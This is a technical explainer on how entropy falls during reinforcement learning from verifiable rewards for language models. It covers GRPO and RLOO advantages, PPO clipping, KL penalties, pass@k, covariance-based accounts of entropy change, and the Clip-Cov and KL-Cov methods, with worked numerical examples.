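# Keeping exploration alive in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards: entropy bonuses, clipping rules and KL penalties

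## Training on checkable answers and how exploration is measured

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming exercises with tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. *Tulu 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) named the method and used a checking function in place of the reward model, a separate neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) applied the method to a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with no worked solutions to imitate, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

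In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model learns only from answers it has produced itself. Exploration means producing answers other than the ones it already favours, and it usually declines during training as the answers grow more alike. Researchers track this decline with entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's choices are. To slow it, they add an entropy bonus to the training objective, loosen the clipping rules that limit how far one round of training can move a probability, or apply a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. They disagree about which of these works and whether the loss of variety does any harm.

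### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, these probabilities are called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters.

For example, a model might write eight solutions to the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" Three give the correct answer, 24. Four give 6 because the model multiplied the exponents in $2^3\cdot 3^2\cdot 5$ without first adding one to each, and one gives 22 because the model left out 1 and 360. The checker reads only the final number and gives 1 to the three right solutions and 0 to the five wrong ones.

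A score of 1 carries little information alone, since on an easy problem every answer earns it. The algorithm therefore compares each score with a baseline, and the difference is the answer's advantage. The most common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It uses the average score of the group as the baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

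$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers. In the example, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.77. Every token in an answer receives the whole answer's advantage. The update therefore raises the probability of every token in the three right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the five wrong ones, including any correct steps before the mistake.

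REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is a similar method that compares each answer with the average of only the other answers. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied it to training language models on human preferences, using an estimator from Kool and colleagues (2019). In the example, a right answer scores 1 against an average of 2/7 among the other seven, an advantage of 0.71. A wrong answer scores 0 against 3/7, an advantage of −0.43. Subtracting the full group's average would give 0.625 and −0.375, and multiplying these by 8/7 gives the RLOO values. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for any group of $G$ answers the two versions differ only by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, which a change of learning rate can compensate for.

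So GRPO differs from RLOO mainly in dividing by the standard deviation, and only slightly in its baseline. If only one answer in eight is right, subtracting the mean alone gives that answer an advantage of 0.875, while GRPO gives it 2.65. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard this extra weight on very hard and very easy questions as a bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. Nathan Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that without the division, questions with only a few correct answers count for less, even though those answers may be a valuable signal. This matters for exploration because its purpose is to find rare correct answers to hard problems.

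### Why a unanimous group gives no signal

If all eight answers end in 24, every score equals the group average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. Bay and Yearick put the two cases and everything between them into one expression. When $k$ of $G$ answers are right, GRPO's update for that problem, before any clipping, equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\right)$$

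where $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the right answers more probable, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The multiplier in front is 0.5 for an even split of eight answers, 0.484 for three right, 0.33 for one right, and zero for none or all.

Unanimous groups are common. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts agree with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts gives no signal in about 66% of cases. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by the open model Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. With groups of 64, the share falls to 17%. The model solved 11.2% of the problems on either all or none of its recorded attempts. These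 figures are for a fixed model, and the share can grow during training. ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers found in *DAPO* (2025) that the proportion of problems with all answers right kept rising during their run. They therefore kept sampling problems until every group in the batch had both right and wrong answers. When they added this filter to a recipe that already had several other improvements, the score on the 2024 competition rose from 42 to 50.

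A model that spreads its probability over several final answers has a success rate $p$ between 0 and 1 on many problems, so its groups often contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose instead that training has put nearly all of the probability on 6 as the number of divisors of 360. All eight answers end in 6, all eight score zero, and the problem does not push the model toward the correct answer, 24, though updates from other problems may still help. Varied wording would not change this, since eight differently phrased derivations of 6 would all score zero. *DAPO* reports something similar in early runs, where entropy fell quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical.

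### Reused samples and the clipped objective

Writing thousands of long answers is slow, so many systems make several updates from one batch. For *DeepSeek-R1*, each round produced 8,192 answers, which the training code split at random into 16 mini-batches, with one update for each. The first update is on-policy because it changes the same model that wrote the answers. By the sixteenth, the model has changed fifteen times since writing them, so the update is off-policy. The *DeepSeekMath* run made only one update after each round of sampling, so it stayed on-policy.

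The importance ratio corrects for the mismatch. Write $w_t$ for the token at position $t$ of an answer and $c_t$ for everything that comes before it, the question included. The ratio is

$$r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(w_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w_t\mid c_t)}$$

with the updated model on top and the model that wrote the answer below. A token that had probability 0.30 at the time of writing and has 0.33 now has a ratio of 1.1. Weighting each token's advantage by this ratio allows for the fact that the old model drew the samples with its own probabilities.

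With nothing to hold it back, this weighted objective can produce very large updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the usual safeguard, an algorithm known as PPO that clips the ratio:

$$L_t=\min\Big(r_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big)\hat A_t\Big)$$

The original algorithm uses the same $\varepsilon$ on both sides, commonly 0.2, so the lower and upper clip bounds are 0.8 and 1.2. If the earlier example token, with an original probability of 0.30, belongs to a right answer, it contributes to the update until its probability reaches 0.36. Beyond that, the objective is flat and the token's gradient is zero. If the token belongs to a wrong answer, it contributes until its probability falls to 0.24. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped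 terms, it can still correct changes in the wrong direction. When a token from a right answer has dropped to 0.20, the unclipped term is smaller, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. The upper bound therefore limits only increases that the reward favours, and the lower bound limits only decreases that it favours. Updates to other tokens can still move a probability past either bound. The two sides have separate symbols because Clip-Higher, a remedy for falling entropy, raises only $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$.

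How much clipping matters depends on how stale the samples become. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring each method on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. Ahmadian and colleagues found almost no effect when they removed clipping from preference training on language models. Their models changed little with each update, and clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss per batch.

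GRPO puts its group advantages into the clipped term, averages over tokens and answers, and subtracts a KL penalty:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(L_{i,t}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the one from which training started. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

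$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{x}\pi_\theta(x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the reference model gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. The penalty's coefficient $\beta$ varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with 0.001, and *DAPO* left the penalty out.

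### Entropy of a token and entropy of an answer

The entropy of the model's choice at a single position is

$$H=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose four tokens have any real chance of coming next. If each has probability 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 nats. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. A certain choice has zero entropy.

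Policy entropy, the figure shown on most training charts, is the average of this quantity over all positions in the model's sampled answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, compute it for each batch of training problems. "Entropy collapse" is a fast fall in policy entropy to near zero.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) defines token entropy and sequence entropy separately. Sequence entropy applies the same formula to whole answers. It equals the sum of the token entropies along an answer, averaged over the answers the model might write, so it can be large even when the average entropy per token is low. At 0.05 nats per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has 50 nats of entropy, as much uncertainty as an even choice among $5\times10^{21}$ texts.

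Neither sequence entropy nor average entropy per token measures how many solution strategies a model uses. Suppose a model chooses between an algebraic and a geometric proof at its first token, with even odds, and then writes 99 fixed tokens. Its sequence entropy is 0.69 nats and its average per token is 0.007. A second model always gives the algebraic proof but chooses evenly between two synonyms at each of 100 positions. Its entropy is a hundred times higher on both measures, but it has only one solution mode (a group of correct answers that use the same core strategy), while the first model has two. A chart of policy entropy can show that a model's choices have become more certain, but not whether the model has lost a method or only some synonyms.

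### Counting successes with pass@k

The more direct test is to let the model attempt a problem repeatedly and see whether it ever succeeds. A model's pass@k on a problem is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Coverage is the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts, which is pass@k at large $k$, averaged over the problems.

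Running exactly $k$ attempts and recording success or failure gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generate a larger number $n$ of answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 16 answers of which 3 are right, pass@4 is $1-715/1820$, or 0.61. A simpler estimate uses the observed success rate of 3/16 to compute $1-(1-3/16)^4$, which gives 0.56. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and gives values that are too low on average.

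The ranking of two models can reverse as $k$ grows. Suppose Model A always solves six of ten problems and never solves the other four. Model B solves five of the ten with probability 0.8 on each attempt, and the other five with probability 0.1.

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Model A is better for a user who wants one answer, but Model B is a better starting point for further RLVR because its groups can contain both right and wrong answers on all ten problems, while Model A's groups never do. Liu and colleagues similarly used pass@8 to indicate whether untrained base models could find any rewarding answers.

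Comparisons of pass@$k$ between models also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one model of 679 million parameters was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Part of a gap between two models at large $k$ may therefore come from a temperature that suits one better than the other.

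Three benchmarks recur in this research. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has hard secondary-school competition problems with integer answers. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, a larger and generally easier set of competition problems. AppWorld tests whether a model can complete everyday digital tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes a run's score by more than three percentage points. *DAPO* averages scores over 32 runs to make them more stable.

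### The dispute

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without any measure to preserve entropy. Entropy fell to near zero while accuracy levelled off, and they conclude that a model gains accuracy by giving up entropy, and stops improving when the entropy runs out. They also caution that experiments with other models, or with off-policy data, have found different patterns. Petrenko and colleagues want developers to monitor and control entropy throughout training, and describe entropy collapse as raising pass@1 but often lowering pass@k. Yet they grant that the best possible policy for a finite task can be deterministic, with zero entropy. Other researchers accept this point and regard most of the fall in entropy as learning, since a model that can reliably count the divisors of 360 should stop giving wrong answers such as 6. A third group argues that average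 entropy is the wrong measure, because uncertainty at a few decisive tokens matters far more than uncertainty elsewhere. If a shortage of entropy does limit models, preserving it should raise pass@1 on unseen problems, widen coverage, or both.

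## Why entropy falls during training

Researchers mostly agree on why entropy falls, though they disagree about whether the fall does harm. A training step lowers entropy at a given position when it mainly favours tokens that already have high probability, and raises it when it mainly favours unlikely ones. Pretrained models tend to be right where they are confident, so rewarding correct answers usually means rewarding likely tokens.

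### The covariance formula

A language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. If an update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_v$, the probability of token $v$ changes by about

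$$\Delta\pi(v)\approx\pi(v)\left(\Delta z_v-\sum_u\pi(u)\,\Delta z_u\right)$$

A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Putting these changes into the formula for entropy, and using the fact that they sum to zero, gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_v\pi(v)\log\pi(v)\left(\Delta z_v-\sum_u\pi(u)\,\Delta z_u\right)=-\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\,\Delta z_v\big)$$

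Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If the logits of likely tokens rise most, entropy falls.

Cui and colleagues, who adapted the derivation from Jiacai Liu, then worked out the logit changes under two training rules. The ordinary policy gradient, on which GRPO builds, changes a token's logit by $\eta\,\pi(v)A(v)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A(v)$ is the token's advantage. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move instead of how far the parameters move, and it changes the logit by $\eta A(v)$. The two entropy changes are

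$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\ \pi A\big)\quad\text{(policy gradient)}$$

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\ A\big)\quad\text{(natural policy gradient)}$$

Natural gradients cost too much computation for routine use on language models, but their formula is easier to work through by hand.

Suppose three tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. One token leads to a right answer and scores 1, while the others score 0. If the most likely token is the right one, the average score is 0.7 and the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. A natural-gradient step with step size $\eta = 0.5$ adds 0.15 to that token's logit and subtracts 0.35 from each of the other two. The probabilities become 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07, and entropy falls to 0.64 nats. The table shows the results for each possible right token, and its last column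 gives the results of the policy-gradient formula with the same $\eta$.

| Probability of the right token | Entropy after a natural-gradient step | Actual change | Natural-gradient formula | Policy-gradient formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.64 | −0.161 | −0.156 | −0.049 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | +0.069 | +0.081 | +0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | +0.077 | +0.075 | +0.016 |

The formulas are close to the true values even though a step of 0.5 is very large. The fall in the top row is about twice the rise in the bottom row under the natural gradient, and about three times the rise under the policy gradient. The policy gradient favours a fall more strongly because it relies on sampling, and a rare token can earn a reward only when the model writes it.

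Learning the answer to a hard problem raises entropy at first but lowers it later. If the rarest of the three tokens is right and the natural-gradient step repeats, entropy peaks at 0.99 nats after three steps, when the three probabilities are most even. After six steps, that token has a probability of 0.69 and entropy has fallen to 0.78 nats, below its starting value.

The covariance formula with $\Delta z_v$ holds for any sufficiently small change in the logits at one position, whatever caused it. For the two versions with advantages, Cui and colleagues also assume a "tabular" policy, in which every token in every context has its own adjustable logit, and advantages that average to zero over the model's own choices. They also ignore that an updated model writes different text and so produces different contexts.

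The tabular assumption is plainly false for a neural network, which uses the same parameters in every context. Petrenko and colleagues derive a version without it:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a')\,u(a)^{\top}u(a')\big]$$

Here $L(a')$ is the log-probability of token $a'$ minus the average log-probability, and $u(a)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $a$ more probable. The product $u(a)^{\top}u(a')$ measures how much an update for one token also changes the probability of another. If it is zero for every pair of different tokens, the formula reduces to a product of advantage, log-probability and probability, similar to the tabular one. This reduced formula is only an approximation, because the probability-weighted sum of the directions is always zero, so they cannot all be at right angles to each other.

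Yu, Li and Wu (2026) found in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that the version with logit changes gave the right direction of entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved models, across six training objectives.

### Confidence, correctness and easy problems

Whether entropy falls over a whole run depends on how often the most likely token is right. Across many positions like the one in the example, the entropy changes in the natural-gradient column would average zero if each of the three tokens were right a third of the time. If the tokens were right 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, matching their probabilities, entropy would fall by an average of 0.085 nats per step.

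A model whose probabilities match its success rates in this way is well calibrated. For such a model, the expected covariance is never negative, because a token's log-probability and its chance of being right rise together. Cui and colleagues attribute the steep early fall in entropy to reinforcement learning strengthening the choices the model was already confident about, since after pretraining its confidence tracks correctness fairly well. Petrenko and colleagues point out that entropy also falls in strictly on-policy training. Reusing old samples can speed the fall, but a well-calibrated starting model would lose entropy without them.

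Cui and colleagues tested the policy-gradient formula on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, using on-policy GRPO. They treated each whole answer as a single action and divided its log-probability by its length. They computed the covariance over the group of sampled answers for each problem, then averaged it over the batch. This covariance and the drop in entropy at each step followed very similar curves, both high early in training and then settling at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout, as it should if entropy keeps falling.

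The abstract's claim that the two quantities "matched exactly" is stronger than the experiment supports. When whole answers are treated as actions, the theorem concerns sequence entropy, but the plotted curve shows average entropy per token. Two curves that start high and then level off could also look alike for many other reasons. The experiment does support the predicted sign and the general account of a strong early effect that weakens.

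In the same experiment, Cui and colleagues sorted problems into three groups by the model's accuracy and found that the easier ones had higher covariance. The likely answers to an easy problem are mostly right and the unlikely ones mostly wrong, so an update makes the likely answers even more likely. On a hard problem, a likely answer is not reliably better than an unlikely one.

The probabilities in the three-token example can also stand for those of whole answers. Rewarding the right answer lowers entropy on an easy problem, where that answer has probability 0.7, but raises it on a hard problem, where it has probability 0.1. The easy problem also produces a signal more often, because a group of eight attempts contains both right and wrong answers 94% of the time when the success rate is 0.7, but only 57% of the time when it is 0.1. Easy problems therefore reduce entropy quickly at the start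 of a run, and they stop contributing directly once the model solves them on every attempt.

### Which tokens lower entropy

The covariance averages over every token the model could have written, but GRPO assigns an advantage only to the tokens it did write. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the effect of one sampled token. They begin with the simplest case, in which an update raises the logit of a single token with probability $p$ by $\varepsilon$ and leaves the others alone. Entropy then changes by

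$$\Delta H\approx-\varepsilon S,\qquad S=p\,(H+\log p)$$

The score $S$ is positive when $p$ is greater than $e^{-H}$. In the example this threshold is 0.45, so raising the common token's logit lowers entropy, and raising either of the others increases it. The threshold depends on the position. A token with probability 0.3 is below it when the only other token has probability 0.7, so making the first token more likely raises entropy. If the alternatives are instead seven tokens with probability 0.1 each, the same token is above the threshold, and making it more likely lowers entropy.

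In a real GRPO step, rewarding the sampled token also pushes down the logits of all the others. Wang and colleagues show that the entropy change then depends on how far the sampled token's score $S_k$ lies above the average score:

$$\Delta H\approx-\alpha\left(S_k-\sum_i p_iS_i\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is the learning rate times the importance ratio times the advantage, so it is negative for a token from a wrong answer. In the example, the average score is 0.171. Rewarding the common token lowers entropy by $0.141\alpha$, while rewarding the tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 raises it by $0.332\alpha$ and $0.321\alpha$ respectively. Penalising a token has the opposite effect.

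The average matters when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the token at 0.45 has a score of 0.026, which is positive but below the average of 0.047. Rewarding that token in a GRPO step raises entropy slightly, because the main effect is to bring its probability closer to that of the most likely token.

Rare tokens have a larger effect each time they appear, but common tokens appear more often. Wang and colleagues prove that these effects cancel if every sampled token has the same advantage, so the expected first-order change in entropy is zero. Entropy can fall steadily only if advantages are correlated with scores, and including that correlation in the average gives Cui and colleagues' policy-gradient formula. When Wang and colleagues tracked the correlation during training, it pushed entropy down more strongly than up. They suggest this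 happens because models tend to reach right answers through "safe", high-probability text, while more exploratory attempts fail more often.

They also tested the score by changing which tokens were used in training. Among tokens from right answers, using only those with a positive $S$ lowered entropy, while using only those with a negative $S$ raised it. The effects reversed for tokens from wrong answers. Removing the positive-$S$ tokens of right answers from otherwise normal training made entropy rise uncontrollably. These results are better evidence than a match between curves because the researchers changed the supposed cause and entropy moved as predicted.

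Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, ran a similar test with a simpler division of tokens:

| | Token from a right answer | Token from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Low probability | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

They counted probabilities above 0.8 as high and below 0.2 as low. In separate runs, they removed 10% of the tokens in one entropy-lowering cell or doubled the weight of 10% of the tokens in one entropy-raising cell. Every run ended with higher entropy than ordinary GRPO.

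Hao and colleagues also criticise how Cui and colleagues score individual tokens. The score is the product of two differences, the token's log-probability minus the batch average and its advantage minus the batch average. On Qwen2.5-7B's first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens scored 5.65 on average, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. The upper half averaged 0.152, so the lower half averaged about −0.146. By this measure, large effects in opposite directions nearly cancel, and the fall in entropy is the small difference between them.

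A batch average mixes positions that have different thresholds. The token with probability 0.3 would receive the same score in both of the settings above, although it has opposite effects on entropy in them. Hao and colleagues measured the actual entropy change at individual positions in three models and found that its correlation with the batch-based score was between −0.00006 and 0.05. Their own estimate, which uses the entropy at each position, reached correlations of 0.39 to 0.42 and rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72. The batch-based score is therefore a poor predictor of a particular token's effect on entropy, even if the average covariance follows the overall trend. The better estimate still leaves much of the variation unexplained. It treats logits as independent, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous theory of how updates to different tokens interact through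 shared parameters.

### What speeds the fall

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied the training conditions one at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, on about 17,000 problems using GRPO with no KL penalty. Each batch had 256 problems with 16 answers to each. They then sampled 64 answers to every test question in mathematics, programming and instruction following.

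They first checked whether entropy tracked variety in the text. Across four runs with different entropy settings, entropy had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the proportion of distinct word sequences in the model's answers. This proportion measures variety only in wording.

Entropy fell further with more updates per batch. It ended at 0.118 nats with one update, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. The extra updates raised rewards on the training problems, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 44.1% to 45.0%, and average pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. Four updates per batch also mean four times as many changes to the model for the same number of batches, so the comparison does not separate the effect of stale samples from that of more training. Extra updates do not always lower entropy, since they made it grow faster when Jin and colleagues raised the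 upper clip bound enough for entropy to grow.

Narrow training data also lowered entropy. Jin and colleagues grouped the problems by similarity, built small training sets from the largest groups, and compared them with random samples of the same size, which should be more varied. All runs used one update per batch.

| Number of problems | Final entropy, similar problems | Final entropy, random problems |
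|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.114 | 0.118 |
| 5,031 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| 2,538 | 0.087 | 0.104 |
| 1,246 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| 616 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

Training on similar problems gave lower entropy at every training-set size except 5,031. Most of these differences were small. The size of the set mattered far more, and entropy dropped sharply at 616 problems. Repetition may explain part of that drop, because a run of a given length repeats a small set more often. The model then has more chances to become certain about each problem, and that certainty can spread to other prompts. Jin and colleagues found that training on mathematics also reduced the model's uncertainty when reading instruction-following prompts, though by less than on mathematics prompts, which could not happen if the logits were independent.

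Clipping also affects entropy. Lowering the lower clip bound deepened the collapse, while raising the upper bound prevented it. Petrenko and colleagues add that rounding numbers to 16 bits can distort clipping enough to lower entropy.

Entropy differed most when Jin and colleagues restricted training by the sign of the advantage. It ended at 0.015 when they used only tokens with positive or zero advantages, and at 0.884 when they used only those with negative or zero advantages. Hao and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own runs. Jin and colleagues conclude that positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. They reason that the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so rewarding samples concentrates probability and penalising them spreads it out.

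This explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the larger effect of each rare token. In the three-token example where the common token is correct, rewarding that token lowers entropy, and so does penalising the two rare ones. The two effects are equal when weighted by how often the model samples each token, provided the advantages are the same size. The first-order formula for a single position therefore cannot explain why the two runs moved in opposite directions. The cause may be shared parameters, effects that build up over many steps, or a changing relation between confidence and correctness. The experiments still show that the balance between positive and negative advantages strongly affects entropy.

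Jin and colleagues found that confidence becomes a worse guide to correctness during training. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probability per token to its right answers than to its wrong ones. After GRPO, both were more probable and the gap between them was narrower. The change was greater in a run that rewarded low entropy and smaller in runs that rewarded high entropy. The researchers call this miscalibration and report only a correlation between it and entropy collapse. A narrower gap would weaken the covariance that drives entropy down, which fits the slower fall that Cui and colleagues observed later in training.

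## The view that running out of entropy caps performance

Cui and colleagues argue that a model gains accuracy by using up entropy, and stops improving when the entropy runs out. This is plausible, since a group of identical answers gives no training signal. They do not think the limit is inherent to reinforcement learning. If the loss of entropy causes the limit, preventing that loss should raise it.

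### The entropy–reward law

The case for this view begins with a pattern across many models, in which most of the entropy loss and most of the accuracy gain come early in training. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math) on mathematics and programming problems, with the usual clip bounds and no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, the shares were 94% and just over 93%.

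They then plotted accuracy on validation problems, $R$, against policy entropy, $H$, and found that one formula fitted every model:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between models and tasks, but these two numbers were enough to fit a curve through more than 200 measurements. $a$ sets how much accuracy the model gains per unit of entropy lost. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy is $b-a$, which *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) calls the theoretical maximum reward for the run.

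Take $a=0.10$ and $b=0.50$ as an illustration:

| Entropy (nats) | $e^{H}$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.718 | 0.228 |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.389 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.400 |

Lowering entropy from 1 nat to 0.1 raises accuracy by 16 percentage points. The last 0.1 nats can add only one more point, however long training continues. The model cannot exceed 40% accuracy unless something changes the curve's coefficients or takes the model off the curve.

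Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B followed the same curve, with the same coefficients, under GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, a method that also estimates rewards for individual steps of an answer. Training on different data changed the curve. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so a developer could estimate a large model's ceiling from runs on smaller ones. If these results hold generally, a better way of computing advantages only moves the model along its curve faster.

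Cui and colleagues also used the law to forecast accuracy. They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The root-mean-square error was 0.9% for mathematics and 1.2% for programming over those 200 steps, and 0.5% and 1.9% at the final step. The curve gives accuracy as a function of entropy, so a forecast for a later step needs either the entropy at that step or an assumption that it will be near zero. That assumption was safe in these runs because entropy nearly always ended near zero.

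### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

If lost entropy sets the ceiling, the obvious remedy is to find the updates that use up the most entropy and restrain them. Cui and colleagues did this with their covariance score, which for token $y_i$ in a batch of $N$ tokens is

$$C_i=\Big(\log\pi(y_i)-\frac1N\sum_j\log\pi(y_j)\Big)\Big(A_i-\frac1N\sum_jA_j\Big)$$

On the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the scores averaged close to zero overall, but the top 20% averaged 0.35, the top 2% averaged 1.39 and the top 0.2% averaged 3.11. Cui and colleagues concluded that a few outliers cause most of the entropy loss, and they proposed two ways to limit their effect.

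Clip-Cov leaves some of the outliers out of the update:

1. Compute $C_i$ for every token.
2. Keep as candidates the tokens with scores between 1 and 5.
3. Choose candidates at random until they make up 0.02% of the batch, or 200 tokens in a million.
4. Set the gradient of the chosen tokens to zero and train on the rest as usual.

KL-Cov keeps the outliers in the update but limits how far they can move:

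1. Compute $C_i$ and rank the tokens.
2. Select the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model, or the top 0.02% for the 32-billion one.
3. For these tokens only, subtract a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1.

This penalty measures distance from the model that generated the batch, rather than from the usual reference model. At the first update on each batch, the current model is still identical to the one that generated it, so the penalty has no gradient. It affects only the later updates on the same batch, of which there were seven in these experiments.

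The highest scores go to unlikely tokens in wrong answers. Cui and colleagues explain entropy collapse mainly through confident tokens that earn high rewards, but such tokens can hardly reach a score of 1. The average log-probability of sampled tokens is about minus the entropy, so at an entropy of 0.25 nats even a certain token is only about 0.25 above the average. The largest positive advantage GRPO can give in a group of eight is 2.65, which limits the score to about 0.66 if the average advantage is zero. With an advantage of −0.77, as in the earlier example about divisors, a token with probability 0.02 in a wrong answer scores 2.8.

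When entropy is below about 0.38 nats, Clip-Cov therefore removes penalties on unlikely tokens in wrong answers. This should still preserve entropy, because penalising unlikely tokens usually lowers it. But it could also help learning for reasons other than average entropy, because the method does not penalise rare choices that happened to appear in a failed attempt.

Cui and colleagues tested both methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table shows three of these, the average they report, and the plain mean of all seven scores, which differs slightly from the reported average.

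| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reported average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 78.8 | 38.6 | 39.1 |
| 7B, Clip-Higher | 18.1 | 11.5 | 79.2 | 38.8 | 39.8 |
| 7B, Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 80.4 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| 7B, KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 80.8 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
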